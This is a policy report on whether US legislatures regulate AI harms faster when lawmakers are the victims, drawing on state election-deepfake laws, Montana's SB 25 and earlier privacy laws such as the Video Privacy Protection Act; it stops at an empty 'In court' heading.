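# Which AI Harms Get Regulated First, and Whether Harm to Lawmakers Explains It

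## The question, the measure and the competing explanations

Governments have passed laws on some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) within months while leaving others alone for years. In the United States, state legislatures have written most of these laws. In August 2024 the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the states had done that year about AI and elections. It found that between January and July, 14 states had enacted rules on deepfakes in political communications. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The Brennan Center found very little new policy on other ways AI could damage an election, such as attacks on its security or attempts to suppress votes.

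Of these risks, political deepfakes affect politicians most directly. This suggests the lawmaker-harm hypothesis, a testable claim that legislatures regulate an AI harm sooner when lawmakers or other powerful people are among its victims. A legislator who has watched a fake video of herself understands the problem without a lobbyist's help and can introduce a bill the same week. But according to the same review, states had also passed measures on consumers' personal data, on sexual images of children made with AI, and on software that discriminates against tenants or job applicants. Legislators are not the typical victims of any of these.

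Legislators' public statements are suggestive but don't settle much. *States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025) analysed 25 committee hearings on bills about deepfakes in campaign advertising. In Idaho the House minority leader, Ilana Rubel, told colleagues that "[t]his could happen to anybody on this committee", and added that her cosponsor had been a victim of manipulated media in his last race. A Florida representative made much the same point to his own committee. Yet most of the testimony concerned whether voters could trust what they saw. The bills themselves, however, heavily emphasise damage to candidates' reputations.

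Bills are probably a better guide to legislators' motives than hearings, because hearings are public and a legislator with a selfish motive has every reason to voice an unselfish one. But a bill that lets candidates sue over fakes of themselves isn't clear evidence of self-interest, since the candidate is the natural person to bring such a case. The speed of lawmaking is a better test because timing is harder to disguise than testimony.

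### From bill to enforceable law

A state law starts as a bill, which a legislator introduces in one chamber. A committee there hears witnesses and can amend the bill, approve it or let it die. If the full chamber then passes it, the other chamber repeats the process (Nebraska has only one chamber), and the governor signs or vetoes the result. A bill can have several committee hearings. Assemblyman Marc Berman spoke for his 2019 bill on deepfakes of candidates, California's AB 730, before the Assembly's elections committee, two Senate committees and then the Assembly's elections committee again.

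MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks legislation, reports that state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, about one in eight. Introducing a bill takes almost no effort, and a sponsor may do it out of interest in the issue or only to display interest.

Enactment is a better sign, but it is weaker than it looks. Of those 144 laws, 27 imposed no duties, and some of these only set up or extended a study group. Others have no practical effect until an agency writes detailed rules. Someone also has to use the law: a prosecutor, an attorney general, or a victim with the right to bring a civil case. Congress's first law on AI deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers sexual images shared without the subject's consent and took effect in May 2026. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that by August advocates were already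 complaining that platforms removed posts inconsistently, and predicting that strong enforcement would take litigation.

Courts and later legislatures can also block or narrow a law. In September 2024, California enacted AB 2839, which came close to a general ban on deceptive election deepfakes, as an emergency measure that took effect on signing. A federal judge soon blocked it. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) records that legislators cut its scope heavily two years later. A tally of enacted laws would still count both states as early movers.

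### The yardsticks

This report uses five measures to compare how quickly laws address different harms. The table below applies them to an invented example in which landlords use AI to add damage to photographs of an apartment so that they can keep the tenant's deposit.

| Yardstick | What counts | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First well-documented harm | An incident that a court, agency, news organisation or researcher has recorded in checkable detail | March 2021: a newspaper shows that a landlord kept a deposit by altering photographs |
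| First binding law | A statute or official rule that covers the harm and that someone can enforce, dated by its signing or adoption | June 2023: one state bans the practice and lets tenants sue |
| Half the states | The date of the 25th state's law | September 2026 |
| First federal statute | An act of Congress on the harm itself | None yet |
| Survival in court | Whether judges have upheld, narrowed or blocked the laws | A judge blocks one state's law in 2024; an appeal court restores it |

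The harm-to-law lag is the time between the first two rows, which is 27 months here. A bill that died in committee in 2022 would not change the lag. If the same state had passed its law in September 2020, before anyone had documented a case, the lag would be minus six months.

Some lags are negative, and election deepfakes show how hard it can be to choose a starting date. In April 2025 Kuckuk (2025), presenting to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures, described adoption by 23 states in a handful of years as fast, but noted that campaigns did not yet use deepfakes much. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) likewise reported little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign on the scale people had feared. The lag could be measured from the first deepfake of any politician anywhere or from the first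 that plausibly moved votes, and the choice can change the result by years. The only way to guard against an arbitrary choice is to name the starting incident and apply the same standard of proof to every harm.

The legislative calendar creates a second distortion. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists four states, including Texas, that hold a regular session only every two years. If a harm comes to light in Texas just after a session ends, legislators there normally can't vote on it for about a year and a half. Differences of a few months between harms therefore mean very little.

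The yardsticks can also disagree. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counts 28 states with laws on political deepfakes by January 2026. Congress had passed none, and in August House Democrats were still talking of pushing a bill the following year. The response was quick by the state yardsticks and nonexistent by the federal one. Any ranking of harms that holds on only one yardstick deserves suspicion.

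### The rival explanations

Several theories of lawmaking would also produce an uneven pattern of AI law, without legislators having any special concern for themselves.

One explanation concerns the public standing of the victims. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, sorted the groups that policy affects by political power and public image. The elderly, veterans and business are "advantaged", powerful and well regarded. The rich and the big unions are "contenders", powerful but resented. Children, mothers and disabled people are "dependents", whom the public likes but who have little power, and criminals are "deviants", who have neither power nor sympathy. Officials who want re-election gain by helping the advantaged, who reward them while everyone else approves, and by punishing deviants, who can't retaliate. Dependents tend to get symbolic laws, because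 officials want to be seen helping them without spending much.

Applied to AI, Schneider and Ingram's theory predicts early and practical help for older people whom criminals cheat with cloned voices, quick but thinly enforced laws for the women and children in sexual deepfakes, and a long wait for people whom software flags for arrest. It also predicts that a man who makes nude fakes of his neighbour will be easier to punish than a software company, since Schneider and Ingram expect regulation of well-regarded businesses to be scarce and contentious.

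Schneider and Ingram's scheme does not include politicians. If they belong with the contenders, which seems fair, the theory predicts that they receive benefits discreetly, under a more respectable description. That would fit Goldberg's finding that sponsors talked about voters but drafted their bills for candidates. However, the sorting was only illustrative. Schneider and Ingram said that nobody had studied how elected officials see these groups, and 25 years later Kreitzer and Smith (2018), in *Reproducible and Replicable*, observed that nobody had yet sorted them systematically. It is therefore easy to choose a group's category after seeing how quickly its law passed.

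In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson asked instead whether a policy's benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. When a few gain and the many who pay barely notice, as with a tax loophole, the policy passes easily; Wilson called this client politics. When many people each gain a little and a few firms bear the cost, only the opponents organise, and the policy usually needs a determined champion to make progress. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter in the textbook *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, reworks the scheme around which side is organised, because politics partly determines who pays. It gives "future victims of gun violence" as an example of a badly organised group, since they don't yet know who they are. Future victims of an AI catastrophe are badly organised for the same reason.

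On Wilson's account, laws against individual wrongdoers should pass quickly and laws that impose costs on AI developers, employers or insurers should pass slowly, whoever the victims are. The 2025 figures seem to fit. MultiState classed 67 of the 144 new laws as deepfake laws, mostly restrictions on what people may do with the tools, and only 28 as placing specific duties on private developers or deployers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) followed 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI and found that about 9% passed, slightly below MultiState's rate for AI bills in general, though the two groups count different things. Neither set of figures records who lobbied against which bills, so they are at most weak evidence for Wilson's explanation.

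Another family of theories centres on timing. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the government agenda, John Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems, proposed solutions, and politics. Law becomes possible when they meet, in a short "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most such windows close unused because attention moves on, so advocates may need to have a solution ready before the attention arrives.

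A focusing event, a sudden and widely reported incident that pushes a problem onto the agenda, often opens a policy window. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes a stricter definition from Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal possible harm to a definable place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and produced the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings draw enormous attention but seldom produce law, because both sides flood the debate.

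If this theory is right, AI laws should follow scandals. Harms that occur one at a time, such as software wrongly rejecting a loan application, should be regulated later, however large their total. Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. This is also the theory's weakness, because one can usually find an incident that came before any given law.

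Kingdon's list of focusing events included "the personal experience of a policy maker", so the lawmaker-harm hypothesis is a special case of his theory. Birkland's stricter definition leaves personal experience out. If a private person suffers something as dramatic and public as what happened to a politician, Birkland would expect a similar response to both cases, while the lawmaker-harm hypothesis predicts a weaker response to the private person's.

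It may also matter whether legislators have a legal template, meaning an existing law, such as one on fraud or harassment, that they can extend to an AI harm with small changes. They can also copy text from other bills. PBS's *The Pathfinder* (2024) refers legislators to model deepfake bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council and the American Bar Association. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, worked with researchers at Brown University on a computer analysis of 1,804 state and federal AI bills and found that they often reuse and refine one another's wording.

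The template explanation predicts that legislatures act quickly where existing law nearly fits and slowly where drafters start from nothing, as with catastrophic risk. But where existing law already covers a harm, legislators may see no reason to pass anything. Cheating someone out of money with a cloned voice is already fraud, for example, so a long lag there would be weak evidence of how well the law protects victims. Election deepfakes are an intermediate case. Members of several committees asked why defamation law wasn't enough, and sponsors replied that its standard of proof is too high for candidates. But many states already required disclaimers on political advertisements, and requiring a label on AI-made content extends those laws only slightly.

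Constitutional limits, by contrast, would make law on political deepfakes slower, milder and more likely to fail in court. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including a good deal of lying, so legislatures have less room to act on fake campaign videos than on fraud. The R Street Institute (2024) found that 18 of the 20 states with political deepfake laws by November 2024 relied on disclosure, a mild remedy, and that the outright bans in the other two, Texas and Minnesota, looked legally shaky. Louisiana's governor vetoed a bill on free-speech grounds. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that tried to stop online platforms from hosting deceptive AI-made political content before an election. If election deepfakes were regulated early despite facing the hardest constitutional obstacles of any AI harm, legislators were under strong pressure to act.

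Party and money explain a lot too, but mostly about which states act rather than which harms they choose. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 state AI bills and found that younger, richer, Democratic-leaning states introduce more of them. A state's income is the same whether its legislature is debating deepfakes or hiring software, so comparing harms within the same states removes most of the effect of these differences. It doesn't remove the effect of federal pressure. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge burdensome state AI laws but spared child safety, and Brennen thinks it may have steered legislators towards that subject in 2026. Dates after the order are therefore weaker evidence of what legislators would have done on their own.

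### What would count against the hypothesis

There are fewer than ten harms and at least six explanations, so a statistical analysis can't show which explanation is right. The remaining option is to compare pairs of harms that are alike in most respects except for their victims, and to decide beforehand which results would count against an explanation.

This report counts a harm as affecting lawmakers only if officials or candidates are documented victims, or are its targets by definition, as with fake campaign videos. Harm to a legislator's family does not count, because legislators have elderly parents and teenage children, and including them would make the hypothesis impossible to refute. Early laws protecting famous performers would support the broader claim about powerful people but would not affect the narrower claim about lawmakers.

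The best comparison is between kinds of deepfake, where the technology is the same and the victims differ. Sensity AI, a company cited by PBS, estimates that more than 90% of deepfakes are pornographic. If legislatures responded only to the amount of harm, they should have regulated sexual deepfakes of private people first and in more states. If they did, and if these deepfakes also came first by the federal measure, that would count against the hypothesis that harm to lawmakers explains the order. The evidence against it would be stronger if states where a deepfake had already targeted a legislator acted no sooner than their neighbours.

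If laws passed quickly on a harm that hardly affects officials, such as chatbots harming children, that would also count against the claim that harm to lawmakers speeds up legislation, especially if the companies were organised and fighting the bills. One such case would not refute the claim, because other things can speed up legislation too. Several would suggest that harm to lawmakers makes little difference.

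Wilson's theory is the most serious rival because, like the lawmaker-harm hypothesis, it predicts quick regulation of election deepfakes. The few people who would benefit have a strong interest in regulation, and there is almost no organised opposition. The predictions differ for voice-clone fraud and sexual deepfakes of private people, where the victims have little power and the perpetrators have no trade association. Wilson's theory predicts quick regulation of these harms too, while the lawmaker-harm hypothesis predicts delay. If laws against them came quickly, the lack of opponents would be enough to explain the speed, without any appeal to legislators' concern about deepfakes of themselves.

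## Before AI: laws passed after officials were harmed

The lawmaker-harm hypothesis can also be tested on privacy and security law, which has a longer record than AI law. Since the 1980s, Congress has repeatedly had to decide how to respond after someone embarrassed, threatened or shot a public official. The table lists the best-known cases, plus one in which the victim was famous but held no office.

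| What happened | When | Federal law that followed | Time taken | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper published Judge Robert Bork's video rentals | September 25, 1987 | Video Privacy Protection Act, November 5, 1988 | 13 months | Every customer |
| A stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer | 1989 | Driver's Privacy Protection Act, September 13, 1994 | About five years | Every driver |
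| A gunman killed Daniel Anderl, a federal judge's son | July 19, 2020 | Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, December 2022 | 29 months | Federal judges and their families |
| Protesters went to Supreme Court justices' homes | May 2022 | Supreme Court Police Parity Act, June 16, 2022 | About six weeks | Justices' families |
| A newly released document showed that the FBI had collected senators' phone records | October 2025 | Right to sue, November 12, 2025 (since repealed) | About a month | Senators |
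| Gunmen shot Representatives Gabrielle Giffords and Steve Scalise | January 2011 and June 2017 | No major gun law | | |

### A judge's videos and an actress's address

In September 1987, during the Senate's hearings on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, a Washington weekly, the *City Paper*, published a profile of him based on the titles of 146 films his family had rented. The Senate Judiciary Committee (1988) named the article as the impetus for the law in its report, *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. Three days after the article appeared, Senator Alan Simpson told the committee that it seemed "more real than anything I know about the right to privacy". Senator Patrick Leahy, counting himself among the possible victims, said it was nobody's business what "Oliver North or Robert Bork or Griffin Bell or Pat Leahy" watched at home. A congressman introduced a bill on October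 21, and President Reagan signed the Senate's version a little over a year later.

Few cases fit the hypothesis better, because the harm was so slight. Bork joked about how dull his films were. The committee mentioned only one similar incident, in which a lawyer in a custody dispute asked for a husband's whole rental history, and Congress probably wouldn't have acted on that alone. The sponsors also wanted to protect library records, but the committee dropped them because it couldn't settle how the rule would apply to law enforcement, so the law protected the kind of record that had embarrassed Bork.

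On the other hand, the drafters had earlier laws to work from. In 1984, Congress had barred cable companies from disclosing what their subscribers watched, and the new law's remedies resembled those in the federal wiretap statute, which the same committee had revised in 1986. Senators also extended the protection beyond people like Bork. Under the *Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, any customer can sue a shop that knowingly discloses their rentals, and the minimum damages are $2,500.

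Schaeffer's case was far graver, and the federal law that followed took longer. Her killer found her home address through a private detective agency, which had got it from California's motor vehicle records. California then tightened its rules, but most states did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Consider Driver-Record Privacy*, and some earned millions of dollars a year by selling driver records to marketers. Senator Barbara Boxer introduced a federal bill in October 1993. The Senate adopted it the next month as part of a larger crime bill, without a public hearing, and it became law in September 1994. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press complained about the lack of a hearing.

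The list of films led to a federal law in 13 months, but the murder did not lead to one for five years. This gap is weak evidence of favouritism towards Washington insiders, because the two cases differed in other ways. The driver law cost states money, and journalists lost a source of information, while the committee approved the video bill unanimously, and a vice-president of the video dealers' own trade association had supplied the custody example. Most of the five years also passed before Boxer introduced her bill, which then became law in under 11 months, compared with just under six for the Senate's video bill.

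### Judges, justices and senators

A man posing as a deliveryman came to the New Jersey home of Judge Esther Salas, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and badly wounded her husband. The man had once had a case before Salas and had found her personal details on the internet. New Jersey's senators wrote a bill to stop data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, from selling federal judges' details. They tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects.

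Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the bill three times, in December 2020, May 2022 and June 2022. He agreed that judges needed protection and wanted the same for Congress. He had been on the baseball field in 2017 when the gunman shot Scalise. In 2022 he told the Senate that his change would add only the words "and Members of Congress" (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2022). The bill's sponsor, Bob Menendez, feared that a wider bill would fail in the House. He also objected that an earlier version of Paul's amendment would have removed the threat of damages, without which brokers had little reason to comply (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2020). Menendez regretted "that in the goal to protect ourselves, we can't protect others". The bill passed as part of the annual defence bill, which the Senate approved by 83 votes to 11 (U.S. Courts, *Congress Passes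 the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act*, 2022). EPIC (2022), a privacy group, warned that the judicial privacy bill's wording would exempt almost all data brokers.

Congress acted much faster for Supreme Court justices than for lower-court judges. On May 9, 2022, after the leak of a draft opinion brought protesters to justices' homes, the Senate passed a bill letting the Court's police protect the justices' families. It passed by unanimous consent with no hearing, and the House agreed by 396 votes to 27. On June 16, the day the bill became law, Senator Rand Paul blocked the lower-court judges' security bill for the third time, as Bloomberg Law's *Rand Paul Blocks Passage of Judge Security Bill for Third Time* (2022) reported.

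The victims' rank probably accounts for some of this difference. Ordinary judges also needed protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Security for the Federal Judiciary* (2023) reports that threats and inappropriate communications against judges and court staff rose from 926 in 2015 to 4,511 in 2021. But the two bills also differed in substance. Congress's *Supreme Court Police Parity Act of 2022* (2022) gave the Court security powers that the other two branches already had and restricted no business, while the Anderl bill restricted data brokers and limited what people could publish.

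Members of Congress have struggled to pass a law hiding their own addresses, which should have come first if they simply legislated for themselves. Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz tried to attach one to a defence bill in 2023 and failed. The idea revived in June 2025, when a gunman who had used "people search" websites killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and shot her colleague John Hoffman. The Senate passed a bill to protect members' addresses on September 29. That day, according to the Congressional Record (2025), Ron Wyden asked senators to give the same protection to all Americans. Cruz objected that Wyden's wording could stop parents from finding out where convicted sex offenders live. Wyden then proposed a narrower version covering state and local officials and survivors of sexual assault and domestic violence. Cruz objected again, fearing that a larger bill would attract enough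 opposition to kill the protection for Congress. By May 2026, the bill tracker wtfvote.us still listed the members' bill, *A bill to improve the safety and security of Members of Congress* (2025), as "held at the desk".

Senators once legislated quickly on their own behalf. In October 2025, Senator Charles Grassley released a 2023 FBI document showing that the bureau had collected the phone records of Senator Cynthia Lummis and seven other senators during Special Counsel Jack Smith's investigation of the January 6 attack on the Capitol. About a month later, senators added a right to sue the government to the bill that would end a long government shutdown. A senator could collect $500,000 for each record, according to *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office.

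Speaker Mike Johnson called the provision "way out of line", but removing it would have prolonged the shutdown, as Cowboy State Daily's *House Passes Bill That Repeals Spying Reparations Provision For Lummis, Others* (2025) explained. The House therefore passed the whole bill on November 12 and voted 426 to 0 the following week to repeal the provision. The Senate did not act, so in January 2026 the House voted 427 to 0 to attach the repeal to a must-pass spending package, and the repeal became law. Marsha Blackburn instead sued Smith on constitutional grounds in September, Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026) reported.

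Lawmakers can act within weeks when they are the victims, if they can hide the measure in a must-pass bill. But a benefit for senators alone lasted only months, and no House member voted to keep it. The video law, which protected everyone and not only officials like Bork, passed with little opposition.

### The shootings that produced no gun law

A gunman shot Giffords in January 2011 as she met constituents in Arizona. Another nearly killed Scalise in June 2017 at a practice for the annual congressional baseball game. Both shootings harmed lawmakers directly, so if the hypothesis were right, they should have quickly led to restrictions on guns.

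After the Arizona shooting, a bill to ban high-capacity magazines like the one the gunman used never reached a vote. The next serious attempt followed the murder of 20 children at a Connecticut primary school in December 2012. With Giffords campaigning for it, a proposal to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online won 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. The National Rifle Association had lobbied against it and warned senators that the vote would count toward its ratings of politicians. Background checks were popular, but few supporters chose a senator based on the issue, while many of the association's members did. Because of the 60-vote rule, the association needed only a minority of senators to block the proposal.

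The opposition also included some of the victims. Scalise said that being shot had strengthened his support for gun rights, and Paul responded to the same attack by asking for hidden addresses. An injury to a legislator may draw attention to a problem, but his existing politics will shape the remedy he wants.

Harm to officials can influence gun laws, but very slowly. A gunman wounded President Reagan and his press secretary, James Brady, in 1981, and the background-check law named after Brady passed in 1993. Congress banned many assault weapons the following year, but that ban expired in 2004. The next major federal gun law did not pass until June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

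### Two attempts at measurement

A handful of stories can't establish whether a personal stake changes how legislators behave on average, but the economist Ebonya Washington tested something close to it in *Female Socialization* (2008). A child's sex is nearly a matter of chance, so legislators with the same number of children but more daughters should otherwise resemble their colleagues, and any difference in how they vote probably comes from the daughters. Using voting scores from 1997 to 2004, she found that each additional daughter made a member of Congress more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. Members with two daughters and no sons scored 18 points higher than those with just one daughter, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), and the effect was similar in both parties.

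In 2023 the political scientist Donald Green and three co-authors repeated Washington's analysis with 20 Congresses, starting in 1981, and found that daughters had no effect on votes on women's issues. Washington's result may reflect an unusual period or chance. Even if it were solid, it would support the lawmaker-harm hypothesis only indirectly, since having a daughter is not an injury and votes don't measure how soon a bill reaches the floor.

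There is more research on the broader claim that government responds to the powerful. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 that pollsters had asked the public about. They compared the estimated preferences of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and the positions of interest groups, with whether the government adopted each change within four years. When one in five affluent people favoured a change, it passed about 18% of the time, and when four in five did, about 45%. Once the views of the affluent and of interest groups were taken into account, those of average citizens made almost no difference.

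Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model tends to understate the influence of middle-income people, partly because their views track those of the affluent so closely that the two groups' effects are hard to separate. Other critics found that the two groups' majorities disagreed on only 185 issues in the same data, and that the affluent won just 53% of those. Gilens and Page had partly anticipated this, writing that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people happen to want it too. Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters less here because people at the 90th percentile of income are a poor stand-in for senators, and the four-year window doesn't distinguish a law that took six weeks from one that took three years.

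### What to expect of AI law

The fast laws above are a selected sample, because laws passed soon after a famous official was harmed make stories that people repeat, so they are easier to find. The Senate committee that described Bork's case also listed 11 other privacy statutes passed between 1970 and 1988, and traced none of them to an injured official. Menendez described an earlier attack much like the one on Judge Salas's family. In 2013 a gunman who had bought a Florida judge's home address online for $1.95 fired a shot that missed the judge's ear by less than two inches. Congress did nothing about the sale of judges' addresses for another nine years. A fair test has to start from a list of harms, including those that led to no law, and there are few enough AI harms to make that possible.

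With that caution, the older cases suggest that an injury to officials gets a subject discussed quickly but does little to overcome organised opponents. As Wilson's theory also predicts, laws against people who make fake videos of candidates should pass quickly, while laws that impose large costs on AI developers should move slowly even when a senator is among the victims. The repeal of the senators' right to sue suggests that sponsors will present deepfake laws as protection for voters, because openly protecting politicians is unpopular. Congress should also act later than the states, few of which have anything like the Senate's 60-vote rule. If legislators imposed expensive duties on AI companies soon after a deepfake of one of their own, over the companies' objections, that would indicate that harm to lawmakers matters more than this history suggests.

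## Election deepfakes

State legislatures began passing laws on election deepfakes years before a serious one appeared in an American campaign. Texas enacted SB 751 in June 2019, and California followed with AB 730 in October. The Texas law made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result.

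In May 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, spread widely after someone slowed it down so that she seemed to slur her words. The video did not prompt the Texas bill, which a state Senate committee had approved by nine votes to none on April 8, about six weeks earlier, according to the bill history in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019). The video may have won some support for California's bill, which became law more than four months later, but the dates alone can't show that. Slowing down a recording takes no AI, so the video was not a deepfake.

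In Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes*, published that July, the Berkeley forensics researcher Hany Farid complained that legislators had written these first bills in a hurry. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, pointed out that bills about politics would not help the larger group at risk, women who had been put into fake pornography.

The law therefore came before the harm. The first AI fake in an American election that agencies and courts recorded in detail was the robocall of January 2024, in which a copy of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Texas acted 55 months before that robocall and 44 months before a fake recording of a Chicago mayoral candidate in February 2023.

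### From two states to thirty-one

The table shows when each state first enacted a law on election deepfakes. The dates come from the June 15, 2026 update of the *Tracker*, a list of every state bill on the subject kept by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for these laws.

| Year | States enacting their first law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Texas, California | 2 |
| 2020–2022 | None | 2 |
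| 2023 | Minnesota, Washington, Michigan | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 21 |
| 2025 | Kentucky, South Dakota, North Dakota, Montana, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island | 28 |
| 2026, to June 15 | Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland, Louisiana | 33 |

The last total is too high by two, because the Massachusetts law expired after about ten weeks and a court struck down Hawaii's. The corrected total is 31, which matches the count in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* in July 2026. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* named Montana as the 25th state in May 2025, but without Massachusetts, the halfway mark came a month later, with Nevada.

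The lawmaker-harm hypothesis does not easily explain why none of the other 48 states passed an election deepfake law for three and a half years after the 2019 laws. Legislators in those states could imagine themselves in a fake video as easily as Texans could. By 2023, cheap tools let anyone make convincing fakes, and a presidential election was coming.

The Biden robocall may have helped draw lawmakers' attention to election deepfakes. Six states enacted their first laws in March 2024, within ten weeks of the call. But Wisconsin's legislators had introduced a version of their bill in November 2023, and New Hampshire, where the calls went out, didn't act until July 2024. Seven more states followed in 2025, when no federal election was near.

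These bills met little resistance. Early in 2025 the R Street Institute counted 83% of votes in favour of bills in Kentucky, Maryland, Montana, South Dakota and Virginia. Almost all the no votes came from Republicans, and only one came from a Democrat. Wilson's theory predicts weak opposition to a law with a few keen beneficiaries and no organised industry against it.

Yet some legislatures have repeatedly failed to pass election deepfake bills. In Alaska, three died in 2024 and two more in May 2026. SB 64, a wider Alaskan bill that passed the Senate in May 2025 and the House in 2026, once included an election deepfake provision, but legislators removed it. Virginia's governor vetoed two bills in March 2025. Louisiana, where bills were vetoed in 2024, took two years and a new bill to enact a law. Alaskan politicians are no safer from deepfakes than Montanan ones, so personal risk can't explain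 why Montana acted and Alaska did not.

### How the laws work

Most states chose disclosure laws, which allow a deepfake if it carries a label. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as the four states that ban deceptive election deepfakes even when they are labelled. Classifying these laws takes some judgement, since the R Street Institute had earlier placed Oregon among the states that require labels.

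The rules usually apply only for a period before an election, most often 90 days, as in South Korea's national ban. Texas uses 30 days, and Colorado uses 60 before a primary and 90 before a general election. A short window restricts less speech, but it leaves a fake unregulated if someone releases it in the summer and it is still circulating in November.

Some states require proof of intent to deceive, while others penalise a distributor who merely should have known that the content was false. The laws generally leave out satire, either by covering only fakes realistic enough to convince a reasonable person or by exempting satire explicitly. They usually exempt news organisations and online platforms as well.

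A few states have gone beyond labels and lawsuits. Colorado requires a deepfake's metadata, the hidden information attached to the file, to identify the AI tool and the time of creation. Maryland's May 2026 law requires the state's elections administrator to respond to credible reports of a deepfake and publish correct information. According to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*, the Maryland debate was influenced by a fake 2024 recording that impersonated a high school principal in Pikesville, not a politician.

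### Montana's law, clause by clause

Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) opens with five reasons for acting. The first is the threat to free and fair elections, and the others concern the person depicted in the deepfake. According to the bill, a deepfake is like a video that someone records under threat, and it could permanently damage the reputation of "an officeholder, incumbent, or candidate" and even endanger that person.

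Section 1 defines "candidate" to include anyone who already holds office. It defines a deepfake as AI-made or digitally manipulated content that depicts a candidate or party and is intended to damage their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. The content must also either lead a reasonable person to think it shows something that really happened or give them a fundamentally different impression than the original recording would.

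Section 2 applies within 60 days of the start of voting. It bars a person or group "working in an official election capacity" from paying for or sponsoring a campaign communication that they knew, or should have known, is a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. The statute doesn't define "official election capacity", so it isn't clear whether the ban covers an ordinary citizen with a social media account. The section protects officeholders only when they are on the ballot.

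The same section lifts the prohibition for anyone who adds a label with wording set by the legislature. The label describes the item as "significantly edited by artificial intelligence" and warns that the speech or conduct shown only looks genuine. On paper, it must be in bold type of at least 12 points. On video, it must stay on screen throughout and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. In audio, it must last at least eight seconds, more than a quarter of a 30-second radio advertisement.

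The exemptions cover satire and parody, news coverage that makes clear the material may be fake, and broadcasters who are paid to run the advertisement. Online services are exempt for what other people post, and platforms that sell advertising are exempt if they told the buyer about the label rules. Responsibility therefore rests almost entirely with the campaign or committee that paid, rather than the companies that spread the fake.

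Under Section 3, a candidate or party can go to court to stop the deepfake, and the judge must put the case ahead of all others if the harm is continuing. The candidate has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A winner recovers legal costs. A candidate who also proves actual damage can collect compensation and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Voters cannot sue, although the deepfake deceives them.

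Section 4 sets penalties that rise with each offence. If the commissioner of political practices, the state's campaign regulator, finds a complaint justified, the first violation brings a civil penalty. The second goes to a prosecutor as a misdemeanor, with up to six months in jail, and the third as a felony, with up to two years in state prison.

The wording of Montana's law supports the lawmaker-harm hypothesis better than the national timeline does. Legislators gave politicians priority in court and cited their reputations as a reason for the law. But they also had a reason besides self-interest for the court priority, since a fast court order for the person depicted is probably the quickest way to take a fake off the air before people vote.

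### What the laws were meant to prevent

Legislators passed 16 of these laws out of fear of what AI might do to the 2024 election. The R Street Institute later found little sign that the fear had been justified. It would be expected to play down the threat, because it opposes the laws on the ground that government shouldn't decide what is true in politics. But the National Conference of State Legislatures, which has no such position to defend, gave Vermont legislators a similar account.

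Supporters can reply that studies may fail to detect a real effect. A national study would not detect the effect of a fake that moves a few hundred votes in a legislative race. Public Citizen's main worry is a video that appears hours before the polls open, when nobody has time to debunk it, and one quiet election doesn't rule that out. The laws may also have deterred some fakes, although most of the laws were only months old in November 2024 and 30 states had none in force.

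Even so, legislatures that were waiting for evidence had reason to slow down after 2024, but seven states passed their first election deepfake laws in 2025. Labels could also do some harm. The R Street Institute argues that voters who learn to distrust labelled content may trust whatever has no label, including the many false claims that no deepfake law covers.

### In court

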